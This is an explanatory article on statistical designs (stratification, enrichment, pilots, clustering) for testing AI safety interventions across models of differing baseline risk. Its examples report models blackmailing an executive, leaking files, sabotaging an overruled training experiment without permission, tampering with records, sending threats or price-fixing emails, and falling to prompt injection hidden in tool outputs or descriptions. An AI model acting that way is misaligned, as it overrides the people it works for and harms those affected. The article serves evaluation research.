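# Stratified and enrichment designs for comparing safety interventions across models that differ in baseline risk

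## Why pooling models with different risks makes interventions hard to compare

Stratified and enrichment designs are for experiments whose subjects differ widely, before any treatment, in how likely they are to show the outcome being studied. Most of the theory comes from survey sampling and from clinical trials, where some patients are far sicker than others. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they test an *intervention*, a measure meant to reduce harmful outputs. A developer can change how a model trains, add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) or restrict what the model may do once it is in use. To learn whether the intervention works, the developer compares systems that have it with systems that lack it, but those systems may have misbehaved at very different rates to begin with.

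The *arms* of an experiment are the conditions it compares. The *control* arm does not receive the intervention, and its rate of harm is the one the intervention must improve on. *Random assignment* places each system in an arm by chance, so a system's properties cannot influence which arm it joins, and any difference between the arms other than the intervention is due to luck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that randomise human users of AI, treats this as a matter of internal validity, which concerns whether an observed difference really comes from the thing under test.

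An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the population it refers to. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from capability testing. The same accuracy figure can describe how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark or on the wider set of similar questions. The second quantity needs a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that set, so two models may differ significantly on the first quantity but not on the second.

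The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one repetition of a study to the next. Researchers commonly call an effect statistically significant when its estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power may miss a real effect or produce an estimate too unstable to trust.

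### What counts as one observation

The smallest candidate unit is the *rollout*, a single sampled attempt by a model at a task or scenario, which a judge scores as harmful or not. A *run* is one complete execution of a training process and produces one *model*. A *deployment* is a model used in a particular setting with its own tools, users and rules, so one model may have thousands of deployments.

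The right unit depends on where the intervention acts. An experimenter can switch a system prompt on or off for each rollout separately. A change to the training data affects every rollout of the resulting model, so the experimenter can only assign it to whole training runs. The unit is the model for a content filter that ships with a finished product, and the deployment for a rule that a human must approve payments. Evaluators still tend to make their claims about models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) attributes this habit to the standard alignment methods, which all operate on the model.

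Ten thousand rollouts of one model are still observations of only one model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case where a model's sampling randomness is off, so repeating a benchmark gives the same answers and adds no information. Yet a test that counts each repetition as new evidence will push the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) as close to zero as the experimenter likes. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Treating saved snapshots from one training run as independent models is the same mistake, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts them as repeated measurements of that run.

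The distinction matters because two runs of the same process often produce noticeably different models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure computer code, a narrow kind of training that can make a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. They trained each model with two random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and scored 720 completions per model. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. On a ten-point alignment scale, the versions of Llama-3.1-70B trained on insecure and secure code differed by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. However, a result that is significant in one run and not in another does not prove that the runs differ.

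*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) separates the two sources of variation more cleanly. Two measurements of the same trained model gave rates of stereotyped answers that differed by 0.013 percentage points. Three training runs with different seeds raised the rate by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 points over the base model, although only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. Adding test prompts cannot reveal this variation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that resampling the prompts shows how a result would change on another set of questions, while the trained models stay fixed.

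In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, suggested that evaluators should test the program that produces a model and treat any one model as a single draw from it. They would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that defines failure, then run the whole training process in each one and count the failures. If the environments are independent draws from some distribution, a process that fails in 5% of environments has less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 of them without a failure (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046), so 60 clean runs are good evidence for a failure rate below 5%. All the rollouts from one of the 60 models, even a million of them, would count as a single observation of the process.

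Kalai concedes that the guarantee covers only further draws from the same distribution, and that the real world has to be a plausible draw from it. Each observation also requires a full training run, and he presented the idea without an accompanying paper. But for anyone testing a change to training, the argument for treating the run as the unit of analysis doesn't depend on the simulations, because the developer will use the process again with new data and new seeds and wants to know what it will produce.

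### A population in three bands

Suppose that a training process yields runs in three bands of *baseline risk*, the rate of harmful rollouts a run would show in a stated setting under the control condition. Suppose also that an intervention halves every run's risk.

| Share of runs | Baseline risk | Risk with intervention | Risk difference | Contribution to the overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
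| 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| All runs | 8.6% | 4.3% | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |

The *risk difference* is the harm rate under control minus the harm rate under intervention. It varies fiftyfold across the bands, while the *relative risk*, the intervention rate divided by the control rate, is 0.5 in every band. More than half of the overall drop in the harm rate comes from the riskiest tenth of runs.

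This already makes published results hard to compare. Suppose one team tests the halving intervention on low-band models and reports a gain of 0.5 percentage points. Another team tests a weaker intervention, which removes only a tenth of the risk, on high-band models, where harm falls from 50% to 45%. Its gain of 5 points looks ten times as large. Relative risks would rank the two correctly, but only because the example assumes that an intervention reduces risk by the same proportion at every baseline risk, which real interventions may not do.

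### When chance puts the risky runs in one arm

A *pooled comparison* sets the overall harm rate of one arm against that of the other and ignores which run each rollout came from. Take 20 runs that mirror the population exactly, 12 in the low band, six in the middle and two at the top, and assign ten to each arm at random. Once the first high-risk run has its place, nine of the 19 remaining places are in the same arm, so the two land together 47% of the time. With the middle band split evenly, three things can happen:

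| Where the two high-risk runs land | Control rate | Intervention rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each arm | 8.6% | 4.3% | Harm halves |
| Both in control | 13.5% | 1.85% | Harm falls by 86% |
| Both in intervention | 3.7% | 6.75% | Harm rises by 82% |

The intervention is the same in every row. An intervention that did nothing would still look effective in the second row, with 13.5% in the control arm and 3.7% in the intervention arm, a fall of nearly three-quarters.

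Adding rollouts to each run makes the problem worse, because the pooled standard error shrinks even though the number of runs stays the same. At 1,000 rollouts per run, a pooled calculation for the bottom row gives a difference of about 3 points with a standard error of 0.3, which looks like overwhelming evidence that a helpful intervention is harmful. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts written from a common template, divides the number of rollouts by a *design effect* of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rollouts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two rollouts from the same cluster. If each run is a cluster, ρ in the three-band population is about 0.26. Ten control runs with 100 rollouts each then give as much information about the overall harm rate as 37 independent rollouts, and increasing to 1,000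 rollouts per run raises that number only to 38.

Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, calculated how often such imbalances arise when the units are fresh draws from a population. If a trait occurs with probability p and each group has n members, the difference between the two counts has variance 2np(1 − p). For ten units per group and a trait that one in ten carries, he finds a 94% chance that the groups are comparable, which he defines as differing by at most a fifth of their size, or two units in this case. Yet in the three-band example, swapping a single low-risk run for a high-risk one changes an arm's control rate by 4.9 points, more than the average effect. Under his formula, the two arms have equal numbers of high-risk runs only about 31% of the time.

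Chance imbalances between arms shrink slowly as samples grow. Chu, Walter and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated clinical trials in which half the patients had a certain trait. The share of patients with the trait differed between arms by five percentage points or more in 42% of trials with 125 patients per arm, and in about 2% of trials with 1,000 per arm. Few developers can afford even 125 separate training runs per arm.

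*Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on medical trials that randomise whole clusters of patients, points out that chance imbalance is not a bias, although with few clusters it can make a difference hard to attribute to the treatment. Saint-Mont therefore goes too far in concluding that randomisation contributes little and that experimenters should build comparable groups deliberately. Over many repetitions the errors in the example cancel out, and a standard error calculated across runs accounts for them. With ten runs per arm drawn afresh from the three-band population, that standard error is about 5.1 points, against a true effect of 4.3, so the study is too imprecise to be of much use. Small panels have a further, smaller problem even when the unit of analysis is right. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, reports that comparisons of 11 to 20 models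 raise false alarms 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

### When most rollouts come from safe models

If the intervention is a system prompt, the experimenter can switch it on or off for each rollout. Both arms can then contain the same models in the same proportions, which removes the imbalance between them. The effect can still be hard to detect, depending on how many rollouts each model supplies. Suppose a team collects 1,000 rollouts per arm, with 950 from low-band models, 40 from the middle band and 10 from the top. It should expect 18 or 19 harmful rollouts under control and about nine under the intervention. The expected difference is 0.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.5, so the team would miss the effect roughly half the time. If the 1,000 rollouts had instead followed the population's proportions (600, 300 and 100), the expected difference would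 have been 4.3 points with a standard error of about 1.

The smaller figure is correct for the average rollout in that sample, and it may be the figure the developer needs if real traffic has the same mix. But it is a poor guide to the average model. For example, if an intervention halves risk in the lower two bands but raises it from 50% to 75% in the top band, the pooled harm rate in the lopsided sample falls from 1.9% to 1.4%, while the average risk across models rises from 8.6% to 9.3%.

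Pooling also distorts the odds ratio, a popular measure of effect, even when the arms balance perfectly. The odds ratio compares the arms on the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. When Chu and colleagues left a strong risk factor out of the analysis, a moderate treatment effect looked weaker than it was, and enlarging the trial beyond 50 patients per arm did not help. The risk difference in a mixed population is an average of the differences within its groups, as the last column of the three-band table shows, but the odds ratio is not an average of the groups' ratios.

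### A control arm with nothing to prevent

At the extreme, every unit in a study is in the safest band and the control arm shows no harm. This is called a *floor effect*, and it leaves no room for improvement because no intervention can lower a rate of zero. Cooper and Velásquez (2026) encountered a floor effect in *Narration-of-Thought* and had prepared for it. Their intervention is a system prompt that makes a model reason as a story in five parts: a protagonist, the people with a stake, the consequences, the uncertainties and, last, a decision. On everyday moral dilemmas, it sharply reduced reasoning that overlooked the people affected.

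Cooper and Velásquez tested whether the benefit carried over to dangerous conduct by rebuilding two scenarios from Anthropic's 2025 work on agentic misalignment. In both, the model acted as an office assistant with access to email. It could blackmail an executive in one scenario and pass confidential files to a competitor in the other. Earlier tests had produced blackmail rates as high as 96%. Cooper and Velásquez ran four models from three vendors on both scenarios, with the narrative prompt and with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. They ran each of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompt three times, and none of the 48 rollouts contained the harmful action.

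They had registered in advance a prediction that the narrative prompt would reduce harm. They had also registered that if no model misbehaved under the ordinary instruction, they would conclude that the setting could not measure the intervention and would not count the result as evidence against it. Without that second entry, a reader might suspect them of explaining away a failure. They think the zeros occurred because the scenarios have been public for so long that current training teaches models to refuse them.

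The samples are too small to establish even that much. With three clean rollouts in a cell, the 95% upper limit on the true harm rate is 63%. Pooling all 24 rollouts under the ordinary instruction lowers the limit to about 12%, but only if every model and scenario has the same rate. The one difference between the arms was that, in the blackmail scenario, all 12 narrative rollouts ran out of space before reaching an explicit refusal, although the reasoning in each rejected blackmail. If explicit refusal had been the outcome measure, the narrative prompt would have appeared to make the models less safe.

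A model's baseline can also fall to zero between two measurements. One day after the main experiment, Cooper and Velásquez ran the same ordinary prompt on the same hosted model, using 30 of the dilemmas. Two reasoning faults that had appeared in 15% and 50% of its answers now appeared in none. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that the vendor had updated the model, though the smaller sample may also explain some of the change. If they had then tested an intervention and compared the results with the previous day's control figures, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the intervention.

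On a standard test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), failure rates were again near the floor, with zeros in 22 of 24 cells, and the researchers moved to a harder benchmark on which models still failed. There, on ten prompts with one model, uncritical acceptance of the user's framing fell from 50% under the ordinary instruction to zero under the narrative one. The sample is tiny, but this time the control arm had failures that the intervention could prevent. *Enrichment* builds this into the design by including more of the units or cases in which harm, or an effect of the intervention, is likely to appear. *Stratification* sorts units into groups of similar expected baseline risk before assignment, so that the experimenter can randomise and compare units within each group.

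## What baseline risk is and how far models differ in it

Grouping models by baseline risk assumes that each model has one and that a pilot can measure it. The term is shorthand for a rate that depends on four things: a model *m*; a scenario, or a distribution of scenarios, *D*; a scoring rule *J*, which marks each rollout as harmful (1) or harmless (0); and a control condition *c*, which covers the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and whatever else stays in place when the intervention is absent. In symbols,

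p(m, D, J, c) = P(J = 1 for one rollout of m, in a scenario drawn from D, under c).

Changing any of the four changes the quantity being measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the same reasoning to attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke misbehaviour that succeed. They treat a published rate as an estimate of a quantity defined jointly by the success criteria, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. If two studies differ in these, comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, and a larger sample would not make the rates comparable.

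The definition also refers to a single rollout. Studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) often count a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that a 1% risk per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. In their main benchmark, a judge model rated none of Llama 2's answers to 50 harmful requests as harmful when no jailbreak was applied. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

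### The true rate and the observed rate

A pilot of n rollouts gives an observed rate, the number of harmful rollouts divided by n. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of this rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true risk. With 20 rollouts, that is 11 percentage points for a true risk of 50%, 6.7 points for 10% and 2.2 points for 1%. Substituting the observed rate for p fails at the extremes, because a pilot with no harmful rollouts would appear to have no error. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including all true rates compatible with the count. For zero harmful rollouts out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 16%.

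Across a panel of models, observed rates vary because the true risks differ and because each pilot is small. The two sources add:

variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/n.

The last term divided by the total is the share of the observed spread that comes from sampling noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a closely related measure for tasks, the intraclass correlation, which is the proportion of the variance between single trials that comes from real differences between tasks. Averaging over several trials per task divides the rest of the variance by the number of trials. In the three-band example, noise makes up about 36% of the spread between runs with five rollouts per run, 12% with 20 and 3% with 100. These averages make the estimates look more reliable than they are, because most of the true variance comes from the riskiest tenth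 of runs. A run with a 10% risk still has a 12% chance of showing no harm in 20 rollouts, and so of being mistaken for a low-risk run.

### Twenty rollouts per model

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a post by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, reports counts that show how much this share can vary. The researchers placed current models from six developers in simulated workplaces, with an auditing model playing the other characters, and had GPT-5.5 score 20 rollouts per model. In the sabotage scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to a training experiment on ethical grounds, but the project lead has overruled it. In the fraud scenario, a founder dissolving his company asks for help that would hide a payment to himself. In the leaking scenario, the model receives evidence that its developer has published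 a misleading safety result. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts using the formula above.

| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Models | Range, out of 20 | Spread due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Blocking or altering the experiment without permission | 12 | 3 or fewer to 19 | 18% |
| Fraud | Tampering with company records | 13 | 0 to 20 | 4% |
| Leaking | Sending confidential information outside | 13 | 0 to 3 | 91% |

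In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened most often, in 19 of 20 rollouts (95% interval 76% to 99%). The post calls Grok 4.3's 3 of 20 the lowest rate, although it also lists 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7. The interval for 3 of 20 is 5% to 36%, so the extremes clearly differ. The other nine of the 12 models are much harder to tell apart. Their counts run from 5 to 13, and even the intervals for 5 and 13 overlap (11% to 47% and 43% to 82%).

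Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 rollouts can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but are too few to rank models by rate. They add that their intervals don't account for the judge's errors, and that they tuned the scenarios against particular models. The warning about ranking applies most strongly to the leaking scenario, where the counts are close to what 13 models with an identical risk of 3.5% would produce. A team could sort models fairly well from 20 rollouts in the fraud scenario, but hardly at all in the leaking one.

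The sabotage counts also depend heavily on the definition of harm. If only covert interventions count, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total falls from 19 to 11 and Kimi K2.6's from 11 to 1. The totals for the other ten models fall to zero, including that of Claude Opus 4.6, which intervened openly in 13 rollouts. A study of covert sabotage would therefore face a floor effect in models that a study of unauthorised action would class as high-risk.

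### The developer's name as a substitute

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against grouping models by developer as a cheaper alternative to pilots. Such grouping assumes that models from one company share training methods and therefore risks. Li, Acquisti and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses over 20 simulated years, usually four agents at a time. Their classifier flagged an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or a false factual claim. It flagged 12.6% of emails overall, but the rates for the 13 models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

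The standard deviation between versions from the same developer averaged 10.0 points, while the standard deviation between the averages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was only 2.2. If developers made no difference, the averages of three groups this size would typically vary by about 5 points by chance. Some of the variation within developers is noise, because one model sent only 21 emails and another 469. At the average rate, the standard error for 21 emails is at least 7 points.

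In the fraud scenario, by contrast, all five Claude models tampered with records in 8 or fewer of 20 rollouts and both OpenAI models did so in 13 or more, although Google's three ranged from 0 to 13. Knowing a model's developer can help predict its baseline risk in some settings but not in others, and a team needs the pilot to find out whether it helps in theirs.

### Does a model have a general level of risk?

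If baseline risk carried over between scenarios, the models that misbehaved most in one would tend to misbehave most in the next. In the counts from Lynch and colleagues, the correlation between sabotage and record tampering rates is −0.14 across the 12 models tested on both. Grok 4.3 intervened in 3 of 20 sabotage rollouts and tampered with records in 19 of 20 fraud rollouts. Twelve models are too few to exclude a moderate positive correlation. The two scenarios also test nearly opposite failures. A model fails the sabotage scenario by overriding an instruction and the fraud scenario by obeying a bad one, so a very obedient model would do well on the first and badly on the second.

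A stricter test keeps the harmful behaviour the same and changes only the route to it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They ran 13 models on four sets of tasks (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and inserted the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. The average success rates were similar, at 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. But the rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 8.8% for outputs and 74.6% for descriptions, while the rate for GPT-4.1 was 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions.

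Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two surfaces. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's rank on one surface was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. Sakib and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to all 6,830 attempts, first with separate effects for the model, the task set, the attacker's goal and the surface, then adding a term that lets the effect of the surface differ by model. This *interaction* term had a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom, where chance alone would give about 12. The calculation treats attempts on the same task as independent and so overstates the evidence, but hardly by enough to matter. A more serious limit is that the study covers only two surfaces and one main family of attack texts.

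The pattern was partly stable across tasks. Sakib and colleagues used three task sets to predict which surface was riskier for each model on the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases (95% interval 60% to 92%). The surface that is riskier for a model in banking may therefore also be riskier in travel, even though the model has no single level of risk.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a compatible result from four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that feeds a model its tasks and tools). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. The generalisability coefficient, which estimates how far differences between models would persist if the benchmark and scaffold changed, was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its interval, based on only five models, ran from 0 to 0.879, too wide to support a single safety score or to rule one out.

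In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the identity of the tested model explained more of the variance in safety scores than the choice of auditing model or judge, even among models that differed only in size. This is some evidence that safety scores within one setting reflect real differences between models, but it doesn't show whether models would keep the same order in a different kind of scenario.

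Risk can also shift within one deployment. In the vending simulations, an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending a counterparty a misaligned email if that counterparty had sent it one among their last five emails, which would raise a 10% risk to about 15%. Comparing each agent only with itself reduced the odds ratio to 1.42. Low stock was associated with odds 1.58 times as high, but that link nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues counted only emails that all three judges flagged. These associations are observational, but if the link with counterparties is causal, a model's baseline risk in a multi-agent test depends partly on which other models are in it.

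### What the scorer contributes

Nguyen and colleagues compared a keyword rule, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, with a judge model that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Attacks that translate a request into a less common language such as Zulu had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword rule, ranking first of eight, and 2.7% under the judge, ranking last. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help with the request. This reversal is in the ranking of attack methods, not models, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it is statistically significant.

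The ranking of models was much more stable in the commerce study. The overall rate ranged from 4.4% to 16.6%, depending on the definition of misalignment and how Li and colleagues combined three judges. But ranking matters more than level for grouping models, and the models' rates under the two replacement judges had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.87 with the original rates.

Even a judge that ranks models in the right order can shrink the measured differences between them. If it flags a share *s* of harmful rollouts and passes a share *t* of harmless ones, a true risk of *p* is measured as *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). Li and colleagues measured *s* = 0.571 and *t* = 0.977 for the part of their classifier that reads the email text. With those values, the three bands at 1%, 10% and 50% would be measured as 2.8%, 7.8% and 29.7%. The estimates of *s* and *t* are rough because they come from 50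 emails labelled by one person, and the figures imply that only seven of those emails were misaligned.

A written rubric does not fully specify a scoring rule, so two judges with the same rubric may apply different rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judge models and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their existing one. Verdicts can also depend on what the prompt says the labels are for. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered yes in 74.4% of calls when the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would help train such refusals away, and in 3.3% when it said that "compliant" labels would do so. The transcripts involved refusals that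 Claude models tend to consider morally important, and judges from other developers made far fewer such errors.

### What a pilot has to hold fixed

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with more data from errors that do not. Averaging over more test items, prompt wordings and repeated rollouts reduces the error each one causes, but it does not remove the effect of the scoring method or the temperature setting (which controls how random a model's output is). A pilot can therefore draw many prompts from the scenarios of interest, as long as every model gets the same ones. The judge model, its prompt and rubric, the temperature, the number of attempts per score and the other agents in a multi-agent test should stay the same throughout.

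The list should also include length limits. When Lynch and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.8's limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the labelling experiment, its measured error rate rose from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the lower limit had cut off some answers before they reached a label. The model must also stay the same between the pilot and the trial, but the team may not be able to control this if the model is hosted. Cooper and Velásquez suspected such a change when two reasoning faults disappeared within a day.

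The pilot's conditions should match the control arm of the planned trial, including the route by which harm can occur. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent. In tests of three models on the banking tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. If a team grouped models by their risk from tool outputs and then tested a defence against poisoned tool descriptions, its strata would predict very little about risk in the control arm.

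A pilot can still be less accurate for grouping models than for estimating an effect, because the strata only need to put models in roughly the right order. A judge that misses 40% of harmful rollouts can still order the models correctly if it misses about the same share for each one. If its errors differ between models, the strata may partly reflect those errors, so the team should check a sample of its verdicts against human labels separately for each model.

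## Grouping models by early behaviour

After a pilot, the experimenter has to sort the models into strata using their observed rates of harm. Other evidence can also indicate future risk. Three kinds of early behaviour can be used to group models, and they differ mainly in when they occur relative to the intervention.

Pilot rollouts take place under the control condition before assignment, so the intervention cannot have affected them. The first steps of a task, such as an agent's first ten actions, and early training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, come from the run under test. They are safe to use for grouping only if they come before the intervention starts. A system prompt acts from the first word of a rollout, and a change to the training data acts from the first training step, so early behaviour already differs between the arms. But if a monitor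 switches on only at the tenth action, or a corrective phase of training begins only at step 100, the team can observe the earlier behaviour under identical conditions, form groups and then assign arms.

### Cut-offs on a pilot rate

The simplest rule sets a threshold, such as calling a model high-risk if at least 4 of its 20 pilot rollouts are harmful. A model with a true rate of 30% then has an 11% chance of being called low-risk, and a model with a true rate of 10% has a 13% chance of being called high-risk. A model at exactly 20% has a 59% chance of being called high-risk. Increasing the pilot to 50 rollouts and the threshold to 10 reduces the first two error rates to 4% and 2%.

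In the three-band example, the threshold of 4 in 20 separates the extremes almost perfectly. A run with a 1% risk practically never reaches it, and a run with a 50% risk falls short in about 1 in 800 pilots. About 29% of the runs in the high-risk group would still come from the middle band, because middle-band runs are three times as common as top-band runs.

A threshold can also produce very uneven groups. In the sabotage counts from Lynch and colleagues, a threshold of 4 would put ten of the 12 models in the high-risk group and two in the low-risk group. A threshold at the median makes the groups equal in size, but it may fall where many models have similar counts, so that one more harmful rollout changes a model's label.

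### Predicted-risk scores

A team usually knows more about a model than one pilot rate. It may know the model's size, its training data and its record in related scenarios. A *predicted-risk score* combines such information into a single number, and the team sorts the units by it. Gui and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design*, use a language model to produce the score for experiments on people. Their procedure has five steps:

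1. Describe the participant, the experiment and both conditions to the language model in plain text.
2. Ask it to predict the participant's outcome under each condition.
3. Add the two predictions to get the score.
4. Sort the participants by score and group neighbours into pairs or sets of four.
5. Randomise within each group.

The sum in the third step comes from a theorem by the economist Yuehao Bai. When each unit is equally likely to join either arm, the best ordering for matched pairs is by the expected outcome under control plus the expected outcome under the intervention. Pairing on a score *h* reduces the variance of the estimated effect, relative to simple randomisation, by the fraction

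Var(E[Y(1) + Y(0) | h]) / (2 × (Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)])),

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a unit's outcomes with and without the intervention. If the score is pure noise the fraction is zero, and in expectation the design does no worse than simple randomisation. A poor score cannot bias the estimate either, because chance still decides which member of each pair receives the intervention.

Gui and Kim tested the method in simulations based on data from four published social-science experiments. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect by 11% to 52% compared with simple randomisation. It did no better than the original design in the one study that had already stratified on a strong predictor, the pupils' school grade. For the simulations, Gui and Kim had to impute each participant's outcome in the arm they had not joined. A language model that predicts people's behaviour fairly well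 may also be much worse at predicting how another model will misbehave.

For fine-tuned models, Schreiber and Goldstein found two possible inputs to such a score. Across 13 models, size correlated with misalignment after training on insecure code (r = 0.67), and more strongly after training on reckless medical advice (r = 0.90). Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more (r = −0.60), although this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A team that assumed well-behaved models would stay well-behaved might therefore rank their risk in reverse order. Pairing by rank would still put similar models together, but the team would label the lower-risk models "high-risk".

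A team could instead estimate the score from its own pilot. Gui and Kim caution that a small pilot may contain too little information to define useful strata.

### Clusters of several features

Clustering puts units together when they have similar values on several measurements, such as refusal rate, number of unauthorised tool calls and reasoning length. In *k-means* clustering, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k starting centres among the units. It assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats both steps until no unit changes cluster.

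A *mixture model* treats each unit as a draw from one of several distributions and estimates the probability that it came from each. If the analyst knew the three bands and their shares exactly, a run with one harmful rollout in 20 would have a 55% probability of belonging to the low band and a 45% probability of belonging to the middle band. K-means would assign the run to a single cluster without showing this uncertainty. A team can use the probabilities to put borderline runs in a separate stratum.

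Neither method uses information about which features predict harm, so the groupings depend heavily on which features are chosen and how they are scaled. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example of feature choice in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, although they built a monitor and did not cluster runs or assign them to arms. They measured a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, along seven directions associated with honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, they recorded how far the model had moved along each direction since the start of fine-tuning.

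Typical activation size varied about eightyfold between models, so K-means on the raw numbers would mostly sort runs by architecture. Nghiem and colleagues divided each movement by the size of the original model's activations before comparing models. Reducing the seven numbers to one also loses information. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

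### Checking whether the groups are stable

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same problem with a method that repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They drew 100 points from a single distribution and asked for three clusters, and the method returned three with clearly different averages. The problem is worse in small panels. If 12 models are split into three clusters, each cluster has four members on average, so one borderline model can change a cluster's average considerably, and asking for four clusters instead of three may rearrange most of the panel.

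A *bootstrap* check repeats the grouping on resampled data. For each model, the analyst draws 20 rollouts with replacement from its 20 pilot rollouts, then forms the groups again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the analyst measures how often each pair of models ends up in the same group. If the groups come from a simple threshold, the analyst can instead count how often each model gets each label. With a threshold of 4 harmful rollouts, a model with 4 in its pilot is high-risk in 59% of resamples and a model with 3 is high-risk in 35%, so their different labels mean little. The bootstrap overstates the certainty of the label for a model with no harmful rollouts, because every resample gives it the same label.

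A second pilot avoids this weakness. With 20 new rollouts, the labels from the two pilots agree 81% of the time for a model with a true rate of 30%, 77% for one at 10% and only 52% for one at 20%. The team can combine the rollouts from both pilots for the final grouping.

A significance test for differences between clusters is invalid if it uses the data that formed them. If 20 models all had a true risk of exactly 20%, a threshold of 4 in 20 would put about 12 of them in a high-risk group with an average observed rate of 26%, and about eight in a low-risk group with an average of 12%. The 14-point difference is more than three standard errors, but it is all noise because the threshold separated the models by chance variation in their observed rates.

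Splitting the units in two does not solve the problem. Gao, Bien and Witten clustered one half of their simulated observations, assigned the other half to those clusters by similarity, and tested only the second half. The false positives persisted because the assignment had again used the noise in the observations being tested. Their remedy is a *selective p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages are equal, calculated only over data sets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends it to tests of one feature at a time.

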